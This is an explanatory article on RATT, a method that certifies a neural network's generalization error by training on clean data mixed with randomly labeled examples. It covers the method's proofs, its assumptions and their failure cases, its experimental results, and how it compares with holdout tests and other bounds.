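# RATT: using randomly labeled data to guarantee that a neural network generalizes

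## What RATT does and the problem it addresses

RATT, short for Randomly Assign, Train and Track, is a method for calculating an upper limit on how often a trained classifier will be wrong about new data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Developers usually test a classifier on labeled examples that they kept out of training. With RATT, the developer instead gives random labels to unlabeled examples, trains the classifier on them together with the correctly labeled data, and calculates the limit from how well the classifier fits each of the two parts. Saurabh Garg, Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Zico Kolter and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University presented the method in *RATT* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021.

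### Two ways to vouch for a classifier

The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. A classifier's *population error* is the probability that it is wrong on a new example, and its *training error* is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. A developer can calculate the training error but can only estimate the population error, which is what matters in use. The difference between the two is the *generalization gap*. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of its training examples and 8% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. When the gap is small, the training error is a good estimate of the population error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe this as "what you see is what you get", a phrase they take from the machine-learning theorist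 Mikhail Belkin.

Practitioners usually estimate a classifier's population error on a *holdout set*, labeled examples that are not used in training. The estimate is fair if the classifier was fixed before the test. But holding out examples leaves fewer to learn from. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024) explain that a large holdout set weakens the model, while a small one may lead the developer to pick the wrong model. The estimate also loses its validity when the holdout set is reused. A developer who compares two hundred versions of a classifier on one holdout set and keeps the best has selected it partly for luck on those particular examples. Garg and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of holdout testing, but they also cite studies that found surprisingly little of it on large benchmark datasets, so it is less clear how much it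 matters in practice.

Learning theorists have favored a different approach, which needs no extra labels. They prove an upper bound on the generalization gap in advance, then add it to the training error. This is easy for a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, since its training error is an average over independent examples and gets close to the population error as the number of examples grows. The argument fails for a trained classifier, because training selects it for doing well on those same examples. The standard solution is *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that with high probability the two errors are close for every classifier in the model class at once, and therefore for the one training selects. For a neural network, the model class is the set of all functions it can compute under some setting of its weights.

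Such a guarantee depends on the capacity of the class, roughly how flexibly it can fit any labels. Straight-line separators, for example, have less capacity than quadratic curves. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the central theorem: a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. Large networks have so much capacity that the bound is usually *vacuous*, meaning no better than guessing would guarantee.

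### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it hard to argue that the fault lies in crude measures of capacity and that networks are simpler in practice than their number of weights suggests. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the labels even though the labels had no relation to the images. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and no regularization (techniques that discourage complicated solutions), it also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. On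 ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The usual capacity bounds depend on the model class, the number of examples and sometimes the inputs, but not on the labels, so they have the same value in both CIFAR-10 runs. The generalization gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The same bound then applies to the network trained on true labels, whose gap was about 14 points. Assuming that training reaches only a small, simple part of the model class doesn't solve this, because the same training procedure also reached the memorizing solutions with only a modest increase in training time.

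*Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of capacity, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each input is labeled +1 or −1 by coin flip, and the function in the class that best matches the labels is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect fit. The complexity is the average score over many rounds of flips. Since the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1, which makes the generalization bound trivial.

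Sterkenburg and colleagues report Belkin's remark that the experiment does not by itself rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how decisively a classifier separates the categories. It also does not rule out RATT's approach, which is to measure how well one trained network did fit random labels, rather than how well the best function in the class could fit them, as Rademacher complexity does. The two can differ because a network that can memorize noise has not always done so by the time training stops.

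### Early learning

Networks trained on a mix of right and wrong labels often fit the right ones first and memorize the wrong ones later. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, Arpit and colleagues showed this in an influential 2017 study. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues with identifying this pattern as the *early-learning* phenomenon.

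A network can learn to give the true labels for wrongly labeled examples several epochs (passes through the training data) before it memorizes the wrong ones. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing between 20% and 80% of the labels to wrong ones. After five epochs, the network gave the true digit for 96% of the wrongly labeled images at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest, and had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and passed the halfway mark around epochs 18 to 23, while accuracy on test images peaked between epochs 3 and 6. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic. Models trained on sums, some with false answers, at first gave the correct answer to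 nearly all the falsely labeled sums and only later reproduced the false answers.

Networks do not always learn the right labels before the wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and found that accuracy rose on the wrong labels before it rose on the right ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. In both cases they computed each training step from the whole dataset, and they suggest that a wrongly labeled example can then affect the step more than a correctly labeled one. Baygorrea and Gomes, like most practitioners, used small batches. The difference in speed that Liu and Lu found was also modest. Still, their result is a reason to treat early learning as common under ordinary training, but to check for it in each case.

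RATT does not assume early learning, the tendency of a network to fit the clean data first. The developer computes RATT's bound after training, from measured errors. The bound can be tight if early learning occurred. Otherwise, it is high and the developer learns little, but it does not make a bad model look good.

### The procedure

A run of RATT goes as follows.

1. The developer starts with *n* correctly labeled training examples, the *clean data*, and collects *m* fresh unlabeled examples from the same distribution. In the main theorem *m* is smaller than *n*.
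2. Each unlabeled example receives a label drawn uniformly at random from all the categories. These examples form the *randomly labeled data*. With two categories, about half of the labels are right by chance. The rest are wrong, and the examples that carry them are the *mislabeled points*. Nobody knows which ones they are.
3. The developer mixes the two sets and trains on the mixture in the usual way, with no special treatment for either part.
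4. During training, the developer tracks two errors separately: the error on the clean data and the error on the randomly labeled data, each measured against the labels used in training.
5. From these two errors, together with *n*, *m* and a chosen level of confidence, the developer computes an upper bound on the population error.

The added noise is fairly light. In their experiments with deep networks, Garg and colleagues set *m* at 20% of *n*, so wrong labels make up about 8% of the mixture in a task with two categories and 15% in a task with ten. Both shares are below the 20% at the low end of the MNIST measurements above.

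With two categories, the *leading terms* of the bound, which depend only on the two errors, are the clean error plus twice the amount by which the random-label error falls below one half. The bound also includes a *finite-sample term*, which allows for chance and shrinks as *m* grows. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean examples and 2,000 randomly labeled ones, about 1,000 of which are mislabeled.

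In the good case, training ends with an error of 2% on the clean data and 49%, or 980 mistakes, on the randomly labeled data. The randomly labeled examples whose labels are right by chance are like the clean data, so the network should miss about 2% of them, or 20. The other 960 mistakes must be on the mislabeled points. With only two categories, disagreeing with a wrong label means giving the right answer, so the network answered correctly on about 96% of the mislabeled points, even though training pushed it toward the wrong answer. It should do at least as well on new examples, where nothing pushes it that way. The leading terms of the bound agree, giving a population error of at most 4%. Garg and colleagues prove the "at least as well" step for some simpler kinds of training but assume it for deep networks.

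In the bad case, both errors are zero because the network fits every training example, including the 1,000 mislabeled points. This is called *interpolation*. The leading terms then come to 100%, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

RATT certifies a model only when its error on the clean labels is low and its error on the random labels is near one half. High error on the random labels is not enough by itself, because a network that simply guesses will miss half of the random labels and half of the clean ones, which brings the leading terms of the bound to 50%.

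A model can be good even when RATT's bound for it is vacuous. Memorizing did hurt the small MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes. At the 20% noise rate, its test accuracy fell from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5% by the end of training, when it had memorized 98% of the wrong labels. But larger networks can behave differently. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 more with random labels, which is essentially a RATT mixture. Among their larger models, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted every random label, although some then grew slightly worse. RATT could not certify those networks at their best, because its bound would be useful only earlier in training, before they had memorized the random labels, when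 they were somewhat less accurate.

### Which model the bound covers

The guarantee applies only to a model trained on the mixture, so certifying an existing model requires training again. If a developer tests a finished classifier on new inputs with coin-flip labels, it will disagree with about half of the labels, whether it is excellent or useless. The error on randomly labeled data is informative only because the model was trained to reduce it, so the random labels have to be present from the start of training.

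The guarantee also does not apply to a model trained on the clean data alone, which is a separate model with its own weights. That model will often be somewhat better, since random labels teach a network nothing about the task, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will do at least as well. A developer must therefore either deploy the model trained on the mixture and accept any loss of accuracy from the random labels, or deploy the other model without a guarantee.

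RATT also needs unlabeled examples from the same distribution as the clean data, and its bound applies only to new examples from that distribution. It suits problems where labels are expensive and unlabeled inputs are plentiful, so that setting labeled examples aside would hurt training. Garg and colleagues do not propose it as "a blanket replacement for the holdout approach".

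## Why the bound holds, and what it assumes

The bound depends on the claim that training on an example does not make a classifier worse at reproducing that example's label, even when the label is wrong. Garg and colleagues prove this for simpler kinds of training and assume it for deep networks. The rest of the argument uses counting and standard sampling theory, and does not depend on the capacity of the model class.

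### The theorem for two categories

Theorem 1 of the RATT paper covers *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means choosing the classifier in the model class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Here the training data are the mixture of *n* clean and *m* randomly labeled examples. Let P be the population error of the resulting classifier, C its error on the clean data and R its error on the randomly labeled data. For any failure probability δ that the developer chooses, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

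P ≤ C + (1 − 2R) + (√2·R + 2 + m/2n) · √(ln(4/δ)/m)

C and 1 − 2R are the leading terms, and the rest is the finite-sample term. Quadrupling the number of random labels roughly halves the finite-sample term, as long as *m* stays small compared with *n*. A smaller δ increases it only slowly, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

Suppose a developer trains a network on 40,000 clean examples and 8,000 randomly labeled ones, and accepts a failure probability of 0.1. The trained network has an error of 0.05 on the clean examples and 0.46 on the randomly labeled ones. The leading terms of the bound are 0.05 + 1 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.13. The square root is about 0.0215 and the factor in front of it is about 2.75, so the finite-sample term is about 0.06. With 90% confidence, the population error is therefore at most about 0.19.

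### The proof

The proof divides the randomly labeled data into mislabeled points and *lucky points*, whose random label happens to be right. Let M be the classifier's error on the mislabeled points and L its error on the lucky points, both measured against the assigned labels. The developer cannot observe M or L.

Lemma 1 shows that, apart from chance variation, M is no higher than the classifier's error on fresh mislabeled points, meaning new examples with wrong labels that were not used in training. This is hard to prove because training selected the classifier partly for its performance on the original mislabeled points, so M is not an average over independent examples. Garg and colleagues get around this by comparing the trained classifier with another one that nobody could compute.

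The proof holds fixed the clean data and the randomly labeled points that happened to get the correct label, and treats only the mislabeled points as random. Each classifier's ideal score is its number of errors on the fixed points plus its expected number of errors on a fresh set of mislabeled points, equal in number to those in the training set. Let *g* be the classifier in the class with the lowest ideal score, and *f* the classifier that ERM selects. The choice of *g* does not depend on the mislabeled points in the training set. Three inequalities follow.

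1. *f* makes no more errors on the training data than *g*, because ERM selects the classifier with the fewest.
2. The training errors of *g* are at most its ideal score, plus an allowance for chance. Since *g* is a single classifier chosen without seeing the mislabeled points, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value, supplies the allowance.
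3. The ideal score of *g* is no higher than that of *f*, by the definition of *g*.

Together, they show that the training errors of *f* are at most its ideal score plus the allowance. The errors of *f* on the fixed points appear on both sides of this inequality and cancel, so M is at most the error of *f* on fresh mislabeled points plus √(ln(1/δ)/m).

A conventional bound uses uniform convergence to limit how much better a classifier from a flexible class can do on its training data than on new data. The theorem does not need this, because Lemma 1 only has to show that the classifier does not do much worse on the mislabeled points it trained on than on new mislabeled points, which holds even when the class is flexible. The argument also works if the developer adds a penalty that depends only on the classifier, such as one on large weights.

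With two categories, a classifier's prediction differs from a wrong label exactly when the prediction is correct. Its error on fresh mislabeled points is therefore 1 − P, and Lemma 1 becomes P ≤ 1 − M, up to chance variation.

Lemma 2 relates M to the error the developer can measure. Random labeling makes about half of the points lucky and half mislabeled, so R is close to the average of L and M, and M is close to 2R − L. The allowance here covers a split that isn't exactly even. The published proof drops a factor of two at this point, though the version for many categories keeps it. Restoring it changes √2·R in the theorem to 2√2·R. This matters little in the example above, where the finite-sample term rises from 0.059 to 0.073 and the bound from 0.19 to 0.20.

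Lemma 3 replaces L, which is unknown, with C. The lucky points and the clean data come from the same distribution and carry correct labels. If training also treats them alike, they are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping a lucky point with a clean one doesn't change the probabilities. The lucky points are then like a random sample from the lucky and clean points combined, so L is close to the error on the combined set. C is the error on the rest of that set, so it must also be close to L. The allowance for the difference between L and C is (1 + m/2n)·√(ln(2/δ)/m), which is the source of the m/2n in the theorem.

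Substituting these results into P ≤ 1 − M gives P ≤ 1 − 2R + C plus the three allowances. In the example, the allowances are about 0.021, 0.014 and 0.024, in the order of the lemmas.

### More than two categories

With *k* > 2 categories, a classifier can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong. For example, it may answer "dog" for a photograph of a cat that was randomly labeled "truck". Disagreement with the assigned label is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it is with two categories, and the bound has to account for this.

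Consider a fresh mislabeled point, whose label is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong ones. The classifier matches this label only if it makes a mistake about the true category, which has probability P, and its mistaken answer happens to be the assigned label, which has probability 1/(k − 1). So the probability of a match is P/(k − 1), and

error on fresh mislabeled data = 1 − P/(k − 1).

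Solving for P gives (k − 1) times the probability of a match. The factor k − 1 is there because only one in k − 1 of the classifier's mistakes shows up as a match with the wrong label, so the observed matches have to be scaled up. Random labeling now makes 1/k of the points lucky, and the same steps as before give the leading terms

C + (k − 1) − kR.

With two categories, this reduces to the earlier formula. With ten, a classifier that ignores the random labels would have an R of about 0.90, so the leading terms would be about equal to C. If R falls to 0.88, those terms rise by 20 percentage points, whereas the same 0.02 fall with two categories would add 4.

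The finite-sample term also grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories, *k*. With ten categories and the example's other numbers unchanged, it is about 0.35. A developer with ten categories therefore needs far more unlabeled data to certify a low error rate with the full bound.

### Linear models trained by gradient descent

ERM is convenient for theory, but finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is usually intractable. A large network that did so would fit every training label, including the random ones, and the bound would be vacuous. Garg and colleagues therefore also study linear models trained by gradient descent, a practical procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error. Here the measure is the squared difference between the model's score for an input and the input's label, which is +1 or −1. The sign of the score gives the predicted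 label.

Only Lemma 1 needs a new proof. It starts from a *leave-one-out* comparison between the model trained on all the data and the model trained without one particular point. Suppose the model trained without the point gives it a score of *s*. If the developer added the point with *s* itself as its label, the model would not change, since it already fits that label perfectly. Now change the label from *s* to the actual label *y*. The scores of a least-squares model depend linearly on the labels, so the score moves by a fixed fraction *h* of the change:

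new score = (1 − h)·s + h·y

The fraction *h*, the point's leverage, lies between 0 and 1, so including the point in training moves its score toward its label. For a label of +1 and an *h* of 0.1, a score of 0.2 rises to 0.28 and a score of −0.5 rises to −0.35. This shift can correct an error on the point but can't create one, so M is at most the leave-one-out error, the fraction of mislabeled points that the model gets wrong when each is left out of training in turn.

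Each left-out point is new to the model that omits it, so the leave-one-out error is a nearly unbiased estimate of the population error. But each point is tested on a different model, and these models share most of their training data. Relating their errors to the population error requires a condition called *hypothesis stability*. It holds if removing one training example changes the error on a new example by at most β/(m + n) on average, for some constant β. Garg and colleagues assume that gradient descent satisfies this condition but do not prove it. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) give the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, as an example that satisfies the condition with a β of about 1.6.

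Stability limits the average squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error. To turn this into a statement that holds with high probability, the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker than Hoeffding's. The allowance from Lemma 1 becomes

√((4/δ) · (1/m + 3β/(m + n))).

With a β of 1, the allowance in the running example is 0.087 instead of 0.021. The difference grows if the developer wants more confidence, because cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this allowance by about 3.2 and the one from Hoeffding's inequality by only about 1.3. Bousquet and Elisseeff get a logarithmic dependence from a stronger condition, uniform stability, which limits the change for every dataset and every example. But they point out that uniform stability is useless for counting classification errors directly. An answer is either right or wrong, so the largest possible change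 is 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for a procedure that always returns the same classifier.

RATT users will usually stop training early, before the model memorizes the random labels, and the linear theorem covers this case only in part. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as training to the end with a penalty on large weights, and the leave-one-out argument does cover the penalized model. Garg and colleagues support this connection by bounding the average squared difference between the two models' scores. But models with nearly identical scores can still classify an input differently, for example if one scores it 0.01 and the other −0.01. If many inputs have scores near zero, the two models' error rates could differ considerably, so extending the guarantee to the early-stopped model requires a further argument that such inputs are rare.

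### The assumption for deep networks

For deep networks, Garg and colleagues assume the conclusion of Lemma 1 instead of proving it. Their Assumption 1, the *overfitting assumption*, is that a network's error on the mislabeled points in its training set is no higher than its error on fresh mislabeled points plus an allowance for chance that shrinks as *m* grows. Lemmas 2 and 3 then give the rest of the bound as before.

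The paper supports its assumption for deep networks with the intuition that training pushes a network toward the labels it is given, and with its two proofs, for ERM and for linear models. It also shows that the assumption follows from two simpler conditions, hypothesis stability and the leave-one-out property that including a point in training does not raise the error on that point, although the allowance for chance then has a weaker dependence on δ. This makes the assumption more plausible, but deep networks need not have either property. A developer also cannot check the assumption from the two errors that RATT tracks, because that would require knowing which labels are wrong.

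The assumption holds trivially for a network that interpolates, because its error on the mislabeled training points is zero and so cannot exceed any other error rate. The assumption is a substantive restriction only when the network has not fit the wrong labels, which is also when the bound is useful.

### Cases that strain the premises

The cases below are constructed to test the argument and are not results from the RATT paper.

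Besides the overfitting assumption, the bound requires that training not use information about which points have random labels. Suppose a learner memorizes the clean data and flips a coin for every other input, including the randomly labeled training points. Its clean error is 0 and its random-label error is about 0.5, so the leading terms of the bound are about 0, but its population error is 50%. The overfitting assumption holds because the learner misses about half of the mislabeled points, both in the training set and in fresh data. Lemma 3 fails because the learner is always right on the clean points but right only half the time on randomly labeled points whose labels happen to be correct. Bousquet and Elisseeff build a similar requirement into their theory by considering only algorithms that ignore the order of the training examples.

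Ordinary training on a shuffled mixture meets this requirement, but a developer could break it by accident, for example by giving the clean examples more weight, training on them first, or applying different image processing to the two sets. Many methods for learning from noisy labels use a trusted subset of the data, and they would be unsuitable here if the clean data were that subset.

A learner can violate the overfitting assumption even when it has no information about the source of each point. Suppose it identifies labels that look wrong, corrects them, and stores the corrected answers for the training inputs, but uses a much worse rule for new inputs. It would predict the correct label for nearly every mislabeled training point, and the bound would be close to zero however bad the rule for new inputs was.

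Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) describe a learner of this kind in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*. They study systems that first learn a representation of the inputs without labels and then fit a simple classifier to it. In their example, the representation is excellent for inputs in the training set and blank for all others. The simple classifier cannot memorize noise, so it does not fit the wrong labels and does well on the training inputs. Its training errors look just like those of a good model, but it can do no better than a trivial rule on new inputs.

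Bansal and colleagues call such behavior irrational, because a wrong label should not help a learner more than no label. Their *rationality gap* is accuracy on wrongly labeled training points, judged by the true labels, minus accuracy on test data. With two categories, this is almost exactly the amount by which a learner violates the overfitting assumption, except that they measure test accuracy on a separate model trained with the correct labels, while RATT concerns a single model trained on the mixture.

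They also prove that a learner with a positive gap could be made more accurate on new inputs. One could add each new input to the training set with a random label, retrain, and use the retrained model's answer. That answer would be about as accurate as the original learner's answers on its wrongly labeled training points, and hence more accurate than its ordinary answers on new inputs. This is impractical because every input requires a full training run. The theorem gives a reason to expect small gaps in well-designed systems, but it doesn't rule out large ones.

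The gaps Bansal and colleagues measured were mostly small. They replaced 5% of the training labels with random ones and tested 22 combinations of model and training method on CIFAR-10. All but one had a gap below 1 percentage point, and the exception had a gap of 3.4. On ImageNet, gaps of 1 to 3 points were common, and the largest was 5.5. The largest gaps on both datasets came from training with augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and so makes the training data differ from the test data. CIFAR-10 has 10 categories and ImageNet has 1,000, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the two-category assumption, but they suggest it may fail by a few points in practice. With two categories, a 3-point violation would make the leading terms 3 points too low.

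The bound also assumes that the unlabeled examples come from the same distribution as the clean data. Garg and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by removing labels from existing datasets. A developer who collects unlabeled inputs later, or from another source, cannot be sure that they do. If the clean photographs come from one camera and the unlabeled ones from another, a network could learn to treat them differently, fitting the clean photographs closely and doing no better than chance on the others. The result would be the same as for the learner that memorizes only the clean set, even though the training data did not mark which labels were random. Lemmas 1 and 2 would still apply to the second camera's photographs, but Lemma 3 would no longer connect them to the clean error. A developer can check for such differences by training a separate classifier to distinguish the clean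 inputs from the unlabeled ones. If it does better than chance on inputs it has not seen, the two sets come from different distributions.

The theorem covers a single classifier, but a developer who computes the bound throughout training will want to keep the version with the best bound. This favors versions whose bound is too optimistic by chance. Garg and colleagues chose when to stop training this way in experiments with 40,000 clean and 8,000 randomly labeled examples.

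The standard correction is to divide the failure probability among the candidates. If the developer fixes 100 checkpoints in advance and wants an overall failure probability of 0.1, each checkpoint gets 0.001. The logarithm in the finite-sample term rises from ln 40 to ln 4,000, which makes the term about 1.5 times as large. In the running example, the term would rise from about 0.06 to 0.09, and the bound from 0.19 to 0.22. This increase is modest, and probably larger than necessary, since neighboring checkpoints are much alike. But it is modest only because the term depends logarithmically on δ, which for deep networks follows from the overfitting assumption. With the stability argument alone, the allowance from Lemma 1 would grow tenfold, from 0.087 to 0.87, and the bound would be vacuous.

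## How tight the bound is, beside holdout tests and other bounds

RATT's bound can come within about 8 percentage points of a deep network's measured accuracy when there are two categories, but it is much looser with ten. A holdout test gives a tighter guarantee from far fewer examples, if the developer has labels for them.

### Experiments with two categories

Garg and colleagues tested the bound in 2021 on image and text datasets. They split the MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and the CIFAR-10 categories into the first five and the last five, and they sorted IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. In the deep-learning experiments, they combined 40,000 clean images with 8,000 randomly labeled ones, and 20,000 clean reviews with 4,000 randomly labeled ones. The image classifiers were multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, and ResNet-18, a network designed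 for images. For the reviews, they trained an LSTM, which reads text word by word, and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model.

Measured accuracy never fell below the bound. For BERT, the bound guaranteed at least 79.8% accuracy with 90% confidence, and the measured accuracy was 88.04%.

The finite-sample term accounts for nearly the whole gap. With 4,000 random labels and a failure probability of 0.1, the square root in the theorem is about 0.030 and the factor in front of it is about 2.8, so the term is about 8.5 points. The gap is 8.2. The leading terms alone would have predicted an accuracy of about 88%, almost exactly what the test showed. (Restoring the factor of two that the published proof drops would lower the certified figure to just under 78%.)

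More unlabeled data should therefore tighten the bound, and it did in a simulation with a linear model. As Garg and colleagues added randomly labeled points, the leading terms got slightly worse, but the finite-sample term shrank faster.

The absence of violations is only limited evidence for the overfitting assumption. In the BERT experiment, the bound allowed 8.5 points for chance, which would have hidden a failure of the assumption by a few points, the size that measurements by Bansal and colleagues suggest.

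### Ten categories and a hundred

Garg and colleagues also trained networks on all ten categories of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the "predicted" accuracies they report from only the leading terms of the bound. The remaining term, which is 30.7 points according to the table's caption, must be subtracted from each prediction to get a guaranteed accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Leading terms only | Full bound | Measured accuracy | Best with clean data only |
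|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

InfoQ's *CMU Develops Algorithm for Guaranteeing AI Model Generalization*, a news report on the method, gives 96.8% as the predicted accuracy for ResNet-18 on MNIST but doesn't mention the caveat about the 30.7 points.

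All four full bounds are better than the 10% that guessing would achieve, but the one for the perceptron on CIFAR-10 is close to it. The paper gives the term as 30.7 points, but its formula with 8,000 random labels gives about 35, which would lower every full bound by about 4 more points. Cutting the term to 5 points would take about 50 times as many random labels, or roughly 400,000, which is ten times the number of clean images in these experiments.

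The bound was vacuous on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, because of the factor *k* − 1. If a network memorizes 1% of the mislabeled examples, the bound's leading terms rise by about 9 percentage points with ten categories and about 99 with a hundred.

Garg and colleagues used an *oracle bound* to show that the networks themselves were not the problem. This lower bound on a network's accuracy on new data is the share of mislabeled training points for which the network still predicts the true label. Memorizing 1% of these points lowers the bound by at most 1 percentage point, however many categories there are. The bound was very tight on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tight early in training on CIFAR-100. The networks' accuracy never fell below the bound, so Garg and colleagues suggest that a stronger theorem may hold when there are many categories.

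The oracle bound is a research tool, because calculating it requires the true labels of the randomly labeled examples. A developer who had those labels could instead keep the examples out of training and use them as a holdout set.

### Memorization and the cost of noise

Large networks eventually memorize the random labels, which makes the bound useless, but a developer can stop training before that happens. InfoQ reports that when a Twitter user asked how to prevent memorization, Zachary Lipton replied that even models that eventually memorize everything first reach "*near* full accuracy at a point where this mechanism assures generalization."

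The experiments support this reply, though "near" covers a range. Garg and colleagues trained a very wide two-layer network on the two-category version of MNIST. Without restraint, the network fitted every random label and became less accurate on new digits, and the bound gave no useful guarantee. They then tried either stopping training early or using *weight decay*, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. With either method, the bound was tight and the random labels barely reduced accuracy. For the deep image networks, they combined weight decay with a high initial learning rate, which means large adjustments to the weights at each early step and also delays memorization.

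Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. Compared with the best model trained on the clean data alone, the model that RATT certified was 0.1 to 0.5 points less accurate on ten-category MNIST, 3.4 points less accurate with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 4.4 with BERT on IMDb and 5.8 with the perceptron on CIFAR-10. These figures probably overstate how much the random labels reduced accuracy, because Garg and colleagues stopped training the clean-data models at the point that gave the highest test accuracy, which a developer without test labels could not do.

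### Comparison with a labeled holdout set

Suppose the developer had true labels for the 8,000 extra images and used them as a holdout set. For a classifier fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2 × 8,000)), which is 1.2 percentage points at 90% confidence, regardless of the number of categories. RATT's finite-sample term with 8,000 random labels is about 6 points with two categories and about 35 with ten.

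With two categories, RATT gets a margin of roughly 6 points from 8,000 unlabeled examples, and a holdout test gets the same margin from about 320 labeled ones. With ten categories, RATT's margin from 8,000 unlabeled examples is roughly 34 points, which a holdout test matches with about ten labeled ones. Taking 320 examples out of a training set of 40,000 would hardly weaken the model, and the holdout test needs no assumption about how networks overfit.

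Reusing the holdout set does not widen the margin much. If the developer compares 200 versions, all fixed in advance, and divides the failure probability among them, the margin on 8,000 examples rises from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. It can rise further if the developer designs each version in response to earlier scores.

RATT therefore makes sense mainly when researchers can't get even a few hundred extra labels. Garg and colleagues likewise propose it for cases where a holdout test isn't available, and they present its main contribution as theoretical.

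### Other bounds based on random labels

Among bounds that need no holdout set, the most similar to RATT's is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the model class fits random labels on average. Proposition 1 of the RATT paper shows that, for tasks with two categories, 1 − 2*R* is at most the Rademacher complexity plus an allowance for chance, where *R* is the trained network's error on the randomly labeled data. The allowance is 2.7 points for 8,000 labels. The inequality holds because the network is one member of the class, so it can't fit the random labels better than the best member does.

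Apart from chance variation, then, RATT's leading terms are never worse than the Rademacher bound, and they can be far better for a large network stopped early. Even in the simulation with a linear model, a Rademacher-type bound was vacuous, while RATT's was tight. For deep networks, however, RATT needs the overfitting assumption, which the Rademacher bound does not.

Bansal and colleagues also use noisy labels to bound the generalization gap, for systems that fit a simple classifier to a representation learned without labels. Their bound depends on the classifier's complexity but not the representation's, so the representation can be a huge network. It requires the training procedure to be robust to noise and to have a small rationality gap. RATT covers networks trained end to end on labels, which may have no simple part for such a bound to rely on.

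### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Compression bounds work because few models have short descriptions. At most 2^*b* models can be written in *b* bits, so the developer can divide the failure probability among all of them, as with a hundred checkpoints. The margin is then roughly √(*b* ln 2/(2*n*)). With 500,000 training examples, a model that fits into 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, has a margin of about 8 points.

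PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this idea. The developer chooses a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution. The penalty grows with the distance between the two. The guarantee usually applies to a randomized classifier, which draws new weights from the second distribution for each prediction.

Neither approach needs extra data or an assumption about overfitting, but the guarantee covers a compressed or randomized version of the model, and the developer usually wants to use the original.

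Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, get around this with unlabeled data. They train a second network, the surrogate, that is easier to certify. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. The original's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without labels.

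Their tightest results come from a simple surrogate. They train it on a random part of the labeled data and test it on the rest, which is an ordinary holdout test. The original network still trains on all of those labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, they certified an error of at most 17.36% with 99% confidence. For a small network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50%, the certified maximum was 1.79%. When they used surrogates certified by PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, the maximums for CIFAR-10 were 28.13% and 35.06%, respectively.

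RATT's full bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 allows an error of about 54%, and it holds with only 90% confidence. The method of Bazinet and colleagues also starts from labeled training data and a batch of unlabeled examples, but it adds no noise to the training, works for networks that have memorized their training data and doesn't need RATT's overfitting assumption. It is the better choice for a developer who can train a second network, called the surrogate. Its main weakness is that it can count the surrogate's mistakes twice. If the original network were perfect and the surrogate wrong on 10% of images, the two would also disagree on 10%, and the bound, which adds the two rates, would be at least 20%.

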